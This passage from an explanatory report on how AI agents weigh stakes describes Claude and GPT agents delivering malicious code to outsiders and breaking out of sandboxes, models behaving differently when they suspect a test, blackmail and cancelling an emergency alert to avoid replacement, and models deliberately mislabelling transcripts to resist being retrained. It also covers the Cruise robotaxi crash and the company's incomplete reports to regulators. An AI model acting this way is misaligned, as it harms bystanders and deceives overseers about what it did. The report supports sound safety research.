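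The losses also fell on people who had not agreed to anything. Yue, Crane and Grigorev chose to use an agent, expected to benefit from it and could have limited what it could reach. None of this was true of the open-source maintainer. Testers who count only their own possible losses will underestimate S and spend too little on containment. Outsiders supplied some of the protection in both incidents: Hugging Face cut off the agents, and the maintainer rejected the code. When Knight Capital asked for relief, the US regulator refused to move the firm's loss onto the rest of the market. California's lawsuit would similarly hold the company that ran the agents responsible for what they did.

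### Newer models and lower rates

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to see how common this behaviour is. Each challenge had a clear target and outsiders whom the agent could attack instead.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
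| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0%, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly declined because an attack would have been wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly saw no practical way to carry one out. A more capable model with the same inclinations as GPT-5.5 might find a way, and the increase across OpenAI's three models, from 0% to 7% to 32%, is consistent with this. However, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% may be weak evidence of what it would do on the real internet.

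The rates for Anthropic's models rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and then fell to almost nothing. Anthropic's own tests show a similar fall. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used login credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2, released in November, in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A more capable model can therefore have a much lower measured propensity for this behaviour than its predecessor. If the improvement holds in real use, it cuts the expected harm from this behaviour by a factor of about 13.

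Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was in a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and that Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), UK AISI reports that a pre-release version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Mythos 5 had raised the possibility in 2% of its runs in the 100 challenges.

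If a model suspected a test in 92% of scenarios and behaved perfectly in those, but misbehaved in the rest at Mythos 5's rate of 39%, its measured rate of misbehavior would be 3.1%. The figure for Mythos 5.2 is therefore compatible with either a thirteenfold improvement or no improvement.

The second possibility is extreme, and some of the improvement is probably real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they recognised the test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to alignment. Separating the two explanations would require scenarios that the models don't recognise as tests, and these are getting harder to build. The researchers had to leave GPT-6 Astra out of their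 replays of the July attack because it suspected a simulation too often for the results to be informative.

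## A robotaxi that moved after a collision

In the July 2026 tests, nobody shut the agents out until days after their first attacks, yet the losses stayed small. An agent that drives a car can injure someone within seconds. On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company that General Motors (GM) largely owned, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath.

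Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with an engineering analysis by the consulting firm Exponent attached. Neither is a neutral source, since Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and GM, as the legal scholar Smith (2024) points out, and large parts of Exponent's analysis are blacked out. The safety researcher Koopman (2024), who reexamines both in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, recommends assuming that they show Cruise in the best possible light, but they still contain plenty that reflects badly on the company.

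### The collision

The empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light next to a Nissan with a human driver. The light turned green and both cars set off towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction, where a woman was crossing against the signal. She walked across the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, with oncoming traffic blocking her way. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her in front of the robotaxi. The Nissan's driver fled.

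| Seconds before (−) or after the robotaxi hit her | What happened | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and a swerve to the right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops on top of her | 0 |
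| 1.83 | It starts to pull over | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid hitting her, and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have. It calculated that braking would have prevented the impact only if it had begun by the moment she landed. A human driver could not have braked that soon, because people need more than a second to react even to a hazard they expect, but a computer perhaps could have.

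Koopman argues that the car had much more warning than that. It had been tracking the woman for over half a minute. Almost five seconds before the impact, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for what such a collision might do. The car had also sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was in its own lane, because it predicted she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

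### Why it moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car where it was or made it pull over, depending partly on where the car had been hit. A frontal collision with a person called for an emergency stop. The software treated a side collision as less severe, and the car was supposed to move to the outermost lane and stop.

To locate the impact, the software used the woman's last tracked position, but it had been losing track of her on and off since the Nissan hit her. Just before the impact, she was mostly out of view of the lidar sensors, which measure distances with laser light. They could detect only one raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact, although the front bumper had hit her.

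The software had also stopped classifying her as a pedestrian, but Exponent found that this made no difference. After a collision, Cruise's software treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a person. This sensible precaution worked, and the car responded as if it had hit a person, but it got the location of the impact wrong.

Even a side impact shouldn't have made the car move, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. The car would probably have stayed still if either the map or the software's estimate of the point of impact had been correct.

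A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them. As the car pulled forward, her body resisted the movement and the wheels began to turn at different speeds. A monitor for mechanical problems detected the mismatch and stopped the car. Without it, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet, according to the Quinn Emanuel report. As with some of the deleted databases, a safeguard built for another purpose limited the damage.

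Cruise had remote staff in Arizona who could see and hear what was happening around a car after a crash. They connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving. It had waited about a twentieth of a second before setting off, so nobody could have intervened in time. Exponent concedes that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking.

### A helpful default in a rare situation

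Pulling over after a crash is usually a good idea because a car that stays in a traffic lane may cause another collision or block an ambulance. San Francisco had complained for months that Cruise cars held up traffic and emergency crews, and Koopman suspects that this criticism influenced the design. The industry calls the resulting stop a "minimal risk condition", but he notes that the term means only that the stop is stable, not that the risk is as low as it could be.

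The robotaxi's mistake resembles the one at PocketOS, where an agent deleted a volume because it falsely believed this would affect only a test copy. Both actions would have been reasonable if the information behind them had been correct. The hosting company later restored the volume, but nobody could undo the harm to the woman. There is no sign that the robotaxi had a hidden goal. Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault in the narrow sense, so the car did what its designers had told it to do after a side impact. The perception system misjudged where the woman was, and the design let the car move before anyone had checked.

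Better perception would help, but some errors will always remain, and the response has to allow for them. Let π be the chance that someone is under the car, B the cost of staying put when nobody is there, and L the extra harm from moving when somebody is. Pulling over is the better choice only if

π × L < (1 − π) × B

Suppose that blocking the lane costs $100 on average in delay and risk, and that dragging a person does $10 million of harm. Pulling over is then a mistake whenever π, the probability that someone is under the car, is above about one in 100,000. Even if there is a 99.9% chance that nobody is there, the car should stay where it is, because moving has an expected cost of $10,000. A program that picks the most likely type of collision and then carries out the standard response, as Cruise's appears to have done, skips this calculation.

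A third option is to wait. Koopman recommends that the car pause briefly while remote staff look at the scene, and that it not move until the position of every person nearby is clear. Under the same assumptions, a minute's pause does very little harm and removes most of the danger. Waiting could do more harm in some places, such as on a railway crossing or in front of a fire engine.

Some Cruise employees called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a crash an "insane hypothetical", and the sequence of events was indeed unlikely. But the rule about waiting only requires accepting that the software may be wrong about where people are after a collision, which doesn't depend on foreseeing this particular crash.

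### The recall

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the collision software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says the defect could appear when the car hits a pedestrian low on the ground in its path. With the new software, the car would have stayed still after the 2 October collision. The report doesn't say how much more often cars would now block a lane after a minor bump.

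Cruise estimated that the defect could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles. Over that distance, the chance of at least one such collision was about 39% at a rate of one per 10 million miles and about 5% at one per 100 million. This makes the estimate of one per 100 million look optimistic, but only slightly, because a car can have many rare defects and people only calculate the rate of one that has already caused a crash.

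A software fault is in every car at once, as it was on Knight Capital's servers after the attempted repair. A fix can also reach every car at once, which is an advantage over human drivers, who learn far less reliably from one another's accidents. Cruise was slow to use this advantage, keeping its driverless cars on the road for more than three weeks after the crash and pausing the whole fleet only after California had suspended its permit.

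### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise's incident team first graded the crash as minor and took two hours to raise it to the top severity level. By the next morning, according to Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise briefed several regulators that day, but its staff never mentioned the dragging aloud. They left the regulators to notice it in a video, which bad internet connections interrupted in some of the meetings.

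According to its *Order of Suspension* (2023), the California DMV, which issues permits for driverless cars, saw footage that ended when the car first stopped. It learned from another agency that the car had then moved again. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permit because the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, received the complete video the day after the crash. But Cruise's written reports, due one day and ten days after the crash, left out the dragging. NHTSA's *Consent Order* imposed a $1.5 million penalty for the omission in September 2024 and required at least two years of extra reporting. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, had already fined Cruise $112,500. According to Claims Journal (2024), this was the maximum, at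 $7,500 a day for the 15 days Cruise withheld information.

In November 2024, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced a $500,000 fine against Cruise in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of filing a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation, and prosecutors agreed to hold off prosecution for three years if it met certain conditions. That charge is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding in January that the evidence did not show an intention to mislead. Cruise handed over the complete video, which is evidence against a planned cover-up but doesn't explain why it left its second written report uncorrected.

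The three fines total about $2.1 million, all for incomplete or false information rather than for the injury. Without the dragging, the crash looked like bad luck caused by another driver, so regulators needed that detail to see evidence of a defect in 950 cars that were still carrying passengers.

### How often robotaxis crash

By Cruise's count, this was the first time one of its cars had injured a pedestrian. It is hard to estimate a rate from a single event. One injury in 5 million miles is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere between one per 200 million miles and one per 900,000 miles.

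Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has the most useful record. It reports that its cars drove more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas through the end of June 2026. It also publishes how many fewer crashes its cars had than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, as both a number and a percentage. These two figures are enough to calculate approximate crash totals and rates.

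| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Airbag deployed | 435 | 78 | 1.6 | 0.29 |
| Any injury | 1,030 | 185 | 3.8 | 0.68 |

These counts include crashes that other people caused. Serious crashes dropped by 95%, but with only three such crashes, the true figure could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Deaths are rarer still, so measuring them well will take much longer.

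Waymo did this analysis itself, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a reduction in crashes. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers. The study covers earlier years and includes minor crashes, so its smaller reduction doesn't contradict Waymo's figures.

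The results apply to a limited kind of driving. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars use only urban roads that the company has already mapped, and Waymo's human benchmark covers surface streets but not motorways. The figures also don't apply to other companies' software, so they can't be used to infer the safety of Cruise's cars, which were also robotaxis in San Francisco.

Quartz reports a 93% drop in pedestrian injury crashes up to March 2026, but Waymo's cars still hit people. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how one struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica in January. An investigation of that crash may find a defect, as Exponent's investigation did, but one crash hardly changes the injury crash rate.

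A very good rate can also hide a bad default. If a defect like Cruise's had made Waymo's cars sometimes drive off with a person underneath, causing one serious injury per 100 million miles, it would have added fewer than three crashes to the total, and the reduction would have been about 90% instead of 95%. Someone who saw only that figure would not suspect the defect.

### When the alternative is also dangerous

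High stakes are usually a reason to keep an agent out of a setting, but robotaxis replace human drivers, who often injure people. In an earlier update, Waymo estimated that its fleet, then driving over 4 million miles a week, was preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. In the formula, S is as large for a robotaxi as for a human driver. If the software makes dangerous mistakes much less often than the person it replaces, keeping it off the road results in more deaths and injuries.

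This argument depends on what the agent replaces. Nobody would otherwise have deleted the PocketOS database that Friday, so the agent only added risk. A robotaxi ride also adds some risk if the passenger would have taken a train. And even if robotaxis spare some people, they may hurt others whom human drivers would not have hurt. The woman in San Francisco suffered a second injury that an attentive human driver would very probably not have caused.

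Even so, automated cars that perform as well as Waymo's would have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Over 100 million miles, human drivers would have about 21 at the rate in the table, and Waymo's cars about one. A defect that caused crashes at the worst rate Cruise estimated would add ten to Waymo's figure, and the total of 11 would still be about half the human one. But a company that fully reported the first of those ten crashes and grounded its cars until it had fixed the software could prevent most of the other nine.

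## Experiments on whether agents take more care when more is at stake

The simple model of expected harm assumes that an agent's propensity for unintended actions, p, stays the same as the possible loss, S, rises. Several experiments bear on whether p stays the same, falls or rises.

For expected harm per action to stay constant, the agent's propensity p would have to fall tenfold with every tenfold rise in the stakes. An agent whose propensity only halves with each tenfold rise is clearly taking more care. But between a $100 order and a $10 million transfer, its propensity falls by a factor of 32 while the possible loss grows by a factor of 100,000, so the expected harm per action is about 3,000 times as high.

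### Blackmail and a cancelled alarm

The best-known experiment with a life at stake is Anthropic's "Agentic Misalignment" study of June 2025, which put 16 models from several companies into simulated office jobs. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes the main scenario. The model read a fictional company's emails, which showed that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The model could accept being replaced or threaten to expose the affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the engineer in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

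Willison describes a harsher version in which the executive who plans to shut down the model is trapped in a server room with lethal heat and oxygen levels. An automated alert has gone out to the emergency services, and the model has a tool to cancel it. Most of the models cancelled the alert when they faced both replacement and a conflict between their goal and the executive's plans.

Anthropic called this version "extremely contrived" and did not expect anyone to set up a model that way. It also said that its scenarios forced the model to choose between failing and causing harm, whereas an agent in a real job could usually object or find another way.

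Even so, the result counts against the idea that danger to someone's life is enough to make every model behave. It can't show whether that danger made the models more careful than in the blackmail scenario, because the scenarios differ in more than the stakes. Blackmail requires writing a threat to a person, while cancelling an alert takes a single command.

### The same scenarios with newer models

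Newer models do much better on these tests. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the original evaluation. In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) tested four newer models on the blackmail scenario and a related one about corporate espionage, and the models refused in all 48 runs. With so few runs, the true rate of misbehavior could still be as high as 6%, but that is far below the 2025 rates. Cooper and Velásquez want harder, less widely known scenarios.

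New scenarios would help partly because models may recognise the old ones. The unbroken run of perfect scores starts with Haiku 4.5. In the report published with that model, which Willison quotes, Anthropic declined to give full results for its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios. The model had often written that it suspected a test, and Anthropic did "not trust it to be representative" of behaviour in a real emergency.

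Training can also improve a model's score on one test without improving much else. Anthropic found that training on scenarios close to the test lowered the blackmail rate but did not improve results on a broader assessment. After such training, Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training scenarios.

Teaching a model reasons for behaving well worked better than showing it good behaviour alone. Training on examples in which the model resisted temptation lowered misaligned behaviour from 22% to 15%, while examples that also included its ethical reasoning lowered it to 3%. Anthropic matched that improvement with examples in which a user faced a dilemma and the model gave advice. Since these examples barely resemble the test, at least some of the improvement in Claude models is probably real.

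Agents that suspect they are being tested don't always behave better. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with a research project it objected to. It did so in seven of the 12 runs in which it wrote that it might be in a test, and in four of the other eight. There were too few runs to show a difference in either direction, and the researchers had searched specifically for scenarios that produce failures.

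### Changing how much harm an action does

*From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the stakes matter by varying them in dilemmas in coding, healthcare, cybersecurity and finance, while keeping the rest of each scenario roughly the same. The agent had three acceptable tools and three harmful ones, and a run counted as misaligned if the agent ended it with a harmful action. At low stakes (minor fines), 88.2% of runs were misaligned, compared with 70.3% at high stakes (major losses or a threat to life).

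The agents took more care, but their propensity for misaligned behavior fell by only about a fifth. If a minor fine counts as a $1,000 loss and a death as a $10 million loss, the stakes rose 10,000-fold and the expected harm rose about 8,000-fold.

Other changes mattered about as much or more. When the simulated environment rejected harmful actions outright, 64.1% of runs were misaligned, compared with 98.7% when it gave only mild warnings. Telling the agent it would be responsible for the outcome lowered the rate from 70.3% to 57.6%.

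We can infer little about ordinary work from the absolute rates, because Wang and colleagues had a model rewrite each story until the conflict was sharp enough. Their definition of the stakes is also not entirely clear. They define them as the severity of the "task consequences", which could include the consequences of failing at the task as well as those of breaking a rule. If failure would be worse, an agent would have a reason to break the rule.

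*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) varied the harm and the benefit separately. A model acting as a manager chose between an option that met its target but hurt people and a safe option that fell short. Every model chose the harmful option less often when it hurt 15% of the people involved instead of 5%. But when the benefit rose from 10% to 50%, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Qwen models chose harm more often, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed.

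In real work, the possible harm and benefit often grow together. A larger trade can lose more money but can also make more, so an agent that responds to both might be no more careful with a large trade than with a small one.

Simhi and colleagues also included scenarios in which the only damage was to cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture, and the benefit clearly outweighed it. A model that responds well to the stakes should protect people but accept the damage to furniture.

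| Model | Protected people | Accepted damage to objects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 7% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 85% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 87% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 13% |

None of the models did well on both. Claude Sonnet 4 was the safest for people, but mostly because it avoided nearly all damage, even to a replaceable chair, so its caution depended little on the stakes. A company that found such an agent useless for routine work might switch to a less cautious one, and then use it for high-stakes work too.

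The models that chose harmful options generally recognised that they were harmful. When Simhi and colleagues asked them which option was more harmful, the models' ratings were close to those of human volunteers. The UK AI Security Institute found a similar gap between what a model said and what it did when it replayed Mythos 5's attack on a software maintainer. Pressure to succeed could also make the models much less careful. After Simhi and colleagues added "Make sure that you achieve your goal. Nothing else matters" to the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro protected people in less than 1% of cases, down from 56%.

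The models date from 2024 and 2025, and they had only two options. With more freedom, some might have proposed a safer plan.

*The Shadow Self* (2026), a study of 21 agents, offers a possible explanation for why agents take much more care in some situations than in others. Agents misbehaved in only about 16% or 17% of cases when the motive was to resist a shutdown, and were more inclined to act unethically to save time or effort. The study suggests that this is partly because blackmail and violence are strongly associated with severe legal consequences, whereas agents tend to justify deception as a way to complete the task.

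If this is right, agents are careful with actions that sound serious, regardless of how much is at stake. Such an agent would refuse to threaten anyone but might run a routine-looking command that deletes a company's records, as the agent at PocketOS did.

### When higher stakes make an agent less reliable

Lynch and colleagues found a case in which raising the stakes had the opposite effect. They gave models transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction, such as one to help with mass surveillance, and asked them to label whether Claude had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant".

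When the prompt gave no explicit consequence for the label, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 27.8% of cases. When the prompt explained that Anthropic would use "non-compliant" transcripts to train future models out of such behaviour, the error rate rose to 85.6%. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that an honest label would protect the refusals, the error rate was 16.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of cases with the original consequence and 3.3% with the reversed one.

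The transcript and the correct answer stayed the same, so the stated consequence caused the change. In some of their reasoning, the models wrote explicitly that a truthful label would teach future models to obey harmful orders. These models arguably took the stakes seriously, but they saw the honest label as the dangerous action.

Higher stakes can therefore raise or lower p, depending on which action an agent expects to cause the loss. They give the agent more reason to be careful if it agrees with its user about what would be harmful, and more reason to disobey if it disagrees.

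Models from other companies mislabelled only 1% to 14% of the transcripts under the original consequence. But Lynch and colleagues had chosen transcripts about issues that matter to Claude models, and other models might mislabel more if the transcripts were about issues that matter to them. An option to decline substantially cut Mythos Preview's error rate, to 4.4%.

### Two reservations under one name

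*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) studies a risk that arises in everyday use. A user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, but there are two reservations under that name. Cancelling is permanent, so the agent should find out which one the user means.

The researchers wrote 16 tasks of this kind and changed what the agent's search tool showed. In some runs the tool listed both records, and in others it showed one record and a count of two, so the agent could work out that another existed and open it. They tested 36 earlier agents and three of the newest models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 Astra). The table gives the share of runs in which the agent went ahead.

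| What the search showed | Earlier agents, average | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two records, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two records, and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

When the only warning was a count, 23 of the 36 earlier agents acted in more than half of their runs. Most of them could report the count correctly when asked, so they had usually not misread it. The newest models opened the second record every time and then did not act. They almost always acted when there was only one record, so their caution was selective, unlike Claude Sonnet 4's in the management test.

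More reasoning had a similar effect within a single model. When the count was two, gpt-oss-120b acted in 95% of runs at low reasoning effort and 3% at high effort, while still nearly always acting when there was one record. An extra instruction to ask when more than one record matched was less successful. It cut earlier agents' average rate of acting from 54% to 9%, but 16 of the 36 became reluctant to act even on a single clear match.

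How careful the newest models are depends on whether the tool gives them some sign of trouble. When the search returned one of two reservations and didn't mention the other, they understandably cancelled the one it returned almost every time. Zhao and colleagues also tried this in a simulated shop, where two customers had the same name and postcode. When the search returned only the wrong customer, the two newest models tested there changed that person's account in about a fifth of conversations. A tool that asked for the customer's street and checked it before revealing an account prevented this, provided the customer gave the right street.

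### Acting more when the action is reversible

Stakes depend partly on whether anyone can undo a mistake, so Zhao and colleagues told 13 of the earlier agents that the action was reversible and gave them a tool to restore the record.

Some agents became bolder. In a version of the task that listed both records but first asked the agent to deal with an unrelated one, four agents acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often. In another version, where the search tool's description said it returned only the first match, three agents acted 29 to 38 points more often.

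If someone can easily restore a reservation, it may be better to cancel the likelier one and mention the other than to interrupt the user with a question. But the agent has to tell the user about the other reservation. Of the 12 agents that acted after seeing a count of two, 11 mentioned the other reservation in at most half of those runs.

If an agent acts more often when its actions can be undone, the extra mistakes can offset the benefit of the undo option. Suppose an agent gets 100 cancellation requests that each match two reservations, and it picks the wrong one half the time it acts. When cancelling is permanent, it acts on 20 requests and makes 10 permanent mistakes. When it can undo the cancellation, it acts on 50 and makes 25 mistakes. If it mentions its doubt in half of these 25 cases, the user can correct 12 or 13 mistakes but doesn't learn about the rest. The user is then no better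 off unless they find out another way, such as from an airline's cancellation email.

In the formula, an undo option raises c, the chance that someone stops or reverses a mistake in time. But it can also raise p, and the agent's silence reduces the gain in c. Railway's 48-hour window for restoring deleted volumes would prevent fewer losses than the earlier calculation suggests if agents that knew about it deleted volumes more readily. Zhao and colleagues did not give the newest models an undo option, so these results may not apply to them.

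### Poker chips and prison sentences

Stakes are easy to measure exactly in games. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play Texas hold 'em poker against copies of themselves. Each player started with 1,000 chips, and the researchers raised the big blind, a forced bet that sets the minimum needed to enter a hand, from 10 chips to 50, 100 and then 200.

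Five of the six models entered fewer hands as the price rose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed the most, by nearly 5 percentage points with each increase. GPT-5.4, the boldest player at the start, mainly raised the bet less often. Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed, but it was already the most cautious and had less room to change.

These results fit the idea that most models respond to higher stakes, but a model that plays fewer hands doesn't necessarily make fewer mistakes. A player who folds too often loses chips to the forced bets, and loses more as those bets rise. The chips also had no value outside the game.

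In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) scaled the penalties in a game while keeping the choice the same. Their models played the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects decide whether to cooperate with each other. If both cooperate, each gets a penalty of 2, and if both defect, each gets 6. If only one defects, that player gets 0 and the other gets 10. Each player gets a lower penalty by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

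The researchers multiplied all four penalties by the same factor, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. In standard game theory, this doesn't change which choice is best, just as converting prices from dollars to cents doesn't change which shop is cheaper. In the poker games, by contrast, each hand cost a larger share of a player's chips.

The models' behaviour changed anyway, but not all in the same direction. Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91%, and it mostly defected when the penalties were tiny. GPT-5.4 Nano also became more cooperative as the numbers grew, while Qwen3 became slightly less so. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate fell and then recovered. The biggest changes came at the low end of the scale, especially where the penalties were fractions. The models showed no consistent pattern between ordinary numbers and very large ones.

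Measuring an agent's care by changing a number in a prompt can give misleading results. If an agent behaves differently when a possible loss goes from 0.5 to 500, it may be responding to the size of the loss or just to the way the number looks. Writing the same loss in several units would help tell the two apart.

### How far propensity follows the stakes

The experiments suggest that most models take somewhat more care when an action would clearly do more harm to others, but they give no evidence that propensity falls nearly as fast as the stakes rise. In the test by Wang and colleagues, assuming a constant p would have overestimated the growth in expected harm by only about a quarter, which hardly matters when the harm grows several thousandfold.

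Even that modest fall may partly be an artifact of testing. A scenario with a dying executive looks more like a test than one with a small fine. If a model behaves better in scenarios that look like tests, its propensity to misbehave will seem to fall as the stakes rise, even if the stakes have no effect in real use.

The differences between generations of models are much larger than the effect of the stakes. The rate of blackmail in the original scenario fell from 96% for Claude Opus 4 to zero for later Claude models, and the rate of acting despite a count of two fell from 54% to zero. The second result is better evidence of real improvement, because cancelling a reservation is an everyday task that gives a model little reason to suspect that its ethics are being tested.

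But zero failures in a small experiment is weak evidence about rare mistakes. Each of the newest models went through 80 runs with a count of two, so its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3.7%. A travel agency might accept that rate for reservations it can rebook. For a $10 million transfer, a 3.7% chance of losing all of it means an expected loss of $370,000.

Zhao and colleagues' tasks would also be a good basis for a cleaner test. A researcher could keep the two matching records and the search tool the same, and change only what the records represent, from restaurant bookings to places on an operating list. The newest models would probably pass when the tool shows the number of matches. A harder version would give them only a vague hint of a second record and measure whether they search for it more thoroughly when a patient could lose an operation.

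## Simulated nuclear crises

Nuclear decisions are the extreme case of the simple model of expected harm. The possible loss, S, can include whole cities. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, so there is almost no recovery window, and the chance of stopping a mistake depends almost entirely on checks before launch. A country under nuclear attack may also retaliate with a larger attack before its leaders know whether the first was a mistake.

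Real evidence about such decisions is scarce. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cyber-Nuclear Fact Sheet* (2022) counts dozens of close calls since 1945 but no accidental, unauthorised or miscalculated launch. Researchers therefore rely on simulations to learn how AI models would behave.

### Kenneth Payne's crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Payne based the two countries loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army.

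On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time, so neither could respond to the other's move until the next turn.

The models chose from a ladder of 30 options, an idea Payne took from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Eight options were concessions, up to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to where they started. Eleven were diplomatic, economic or conventional military moves. The last ten involved nuclear weapons, from announcing that their use was "under consideration" to attacking the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gave each option a number from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained "territory", which stood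 for any kind of advantage, and a lead of five points won the game.

| Model | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use (450 or above) | Strategic threat (850 or above) | All-out nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Tactical weapons are meant for military targets on the battlefield, while the strategic options threaten or destroy cities. At least one side reached the tactical level in 95% of games and the strategic level in 76%. All-out war occurred three times. The 95% figure may be slightly too high as a measure of nuclear use, because it includes every option from 450 up, and two of those are only threats. Payne notes three strategic threats made before either side had used a nuclear weapon.

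No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing badly. The mildest action they chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times, in about 7% of their moves.

Nuclear use rarely made an opponent back down. After a model went to 450 or above, its opponent stepped down on the next turn in 4 of 28 cases. If the opponent had struck back in the other 24, each strike would have had an 86% chance of provoking another, and one mistaken strike would have led to an average of seven strikes, including the first. Seven is an upper bound, because some of those 24 responses were surely less than a new strike. But even if only half of all strikes provoked another, one mistaken strike would lead to an average of two, so retaliation would double the harm from the original mistake.

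### GPT-5.2 and the deadline

Nine of the games had no deadline other than a 40-turn maximum. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won.

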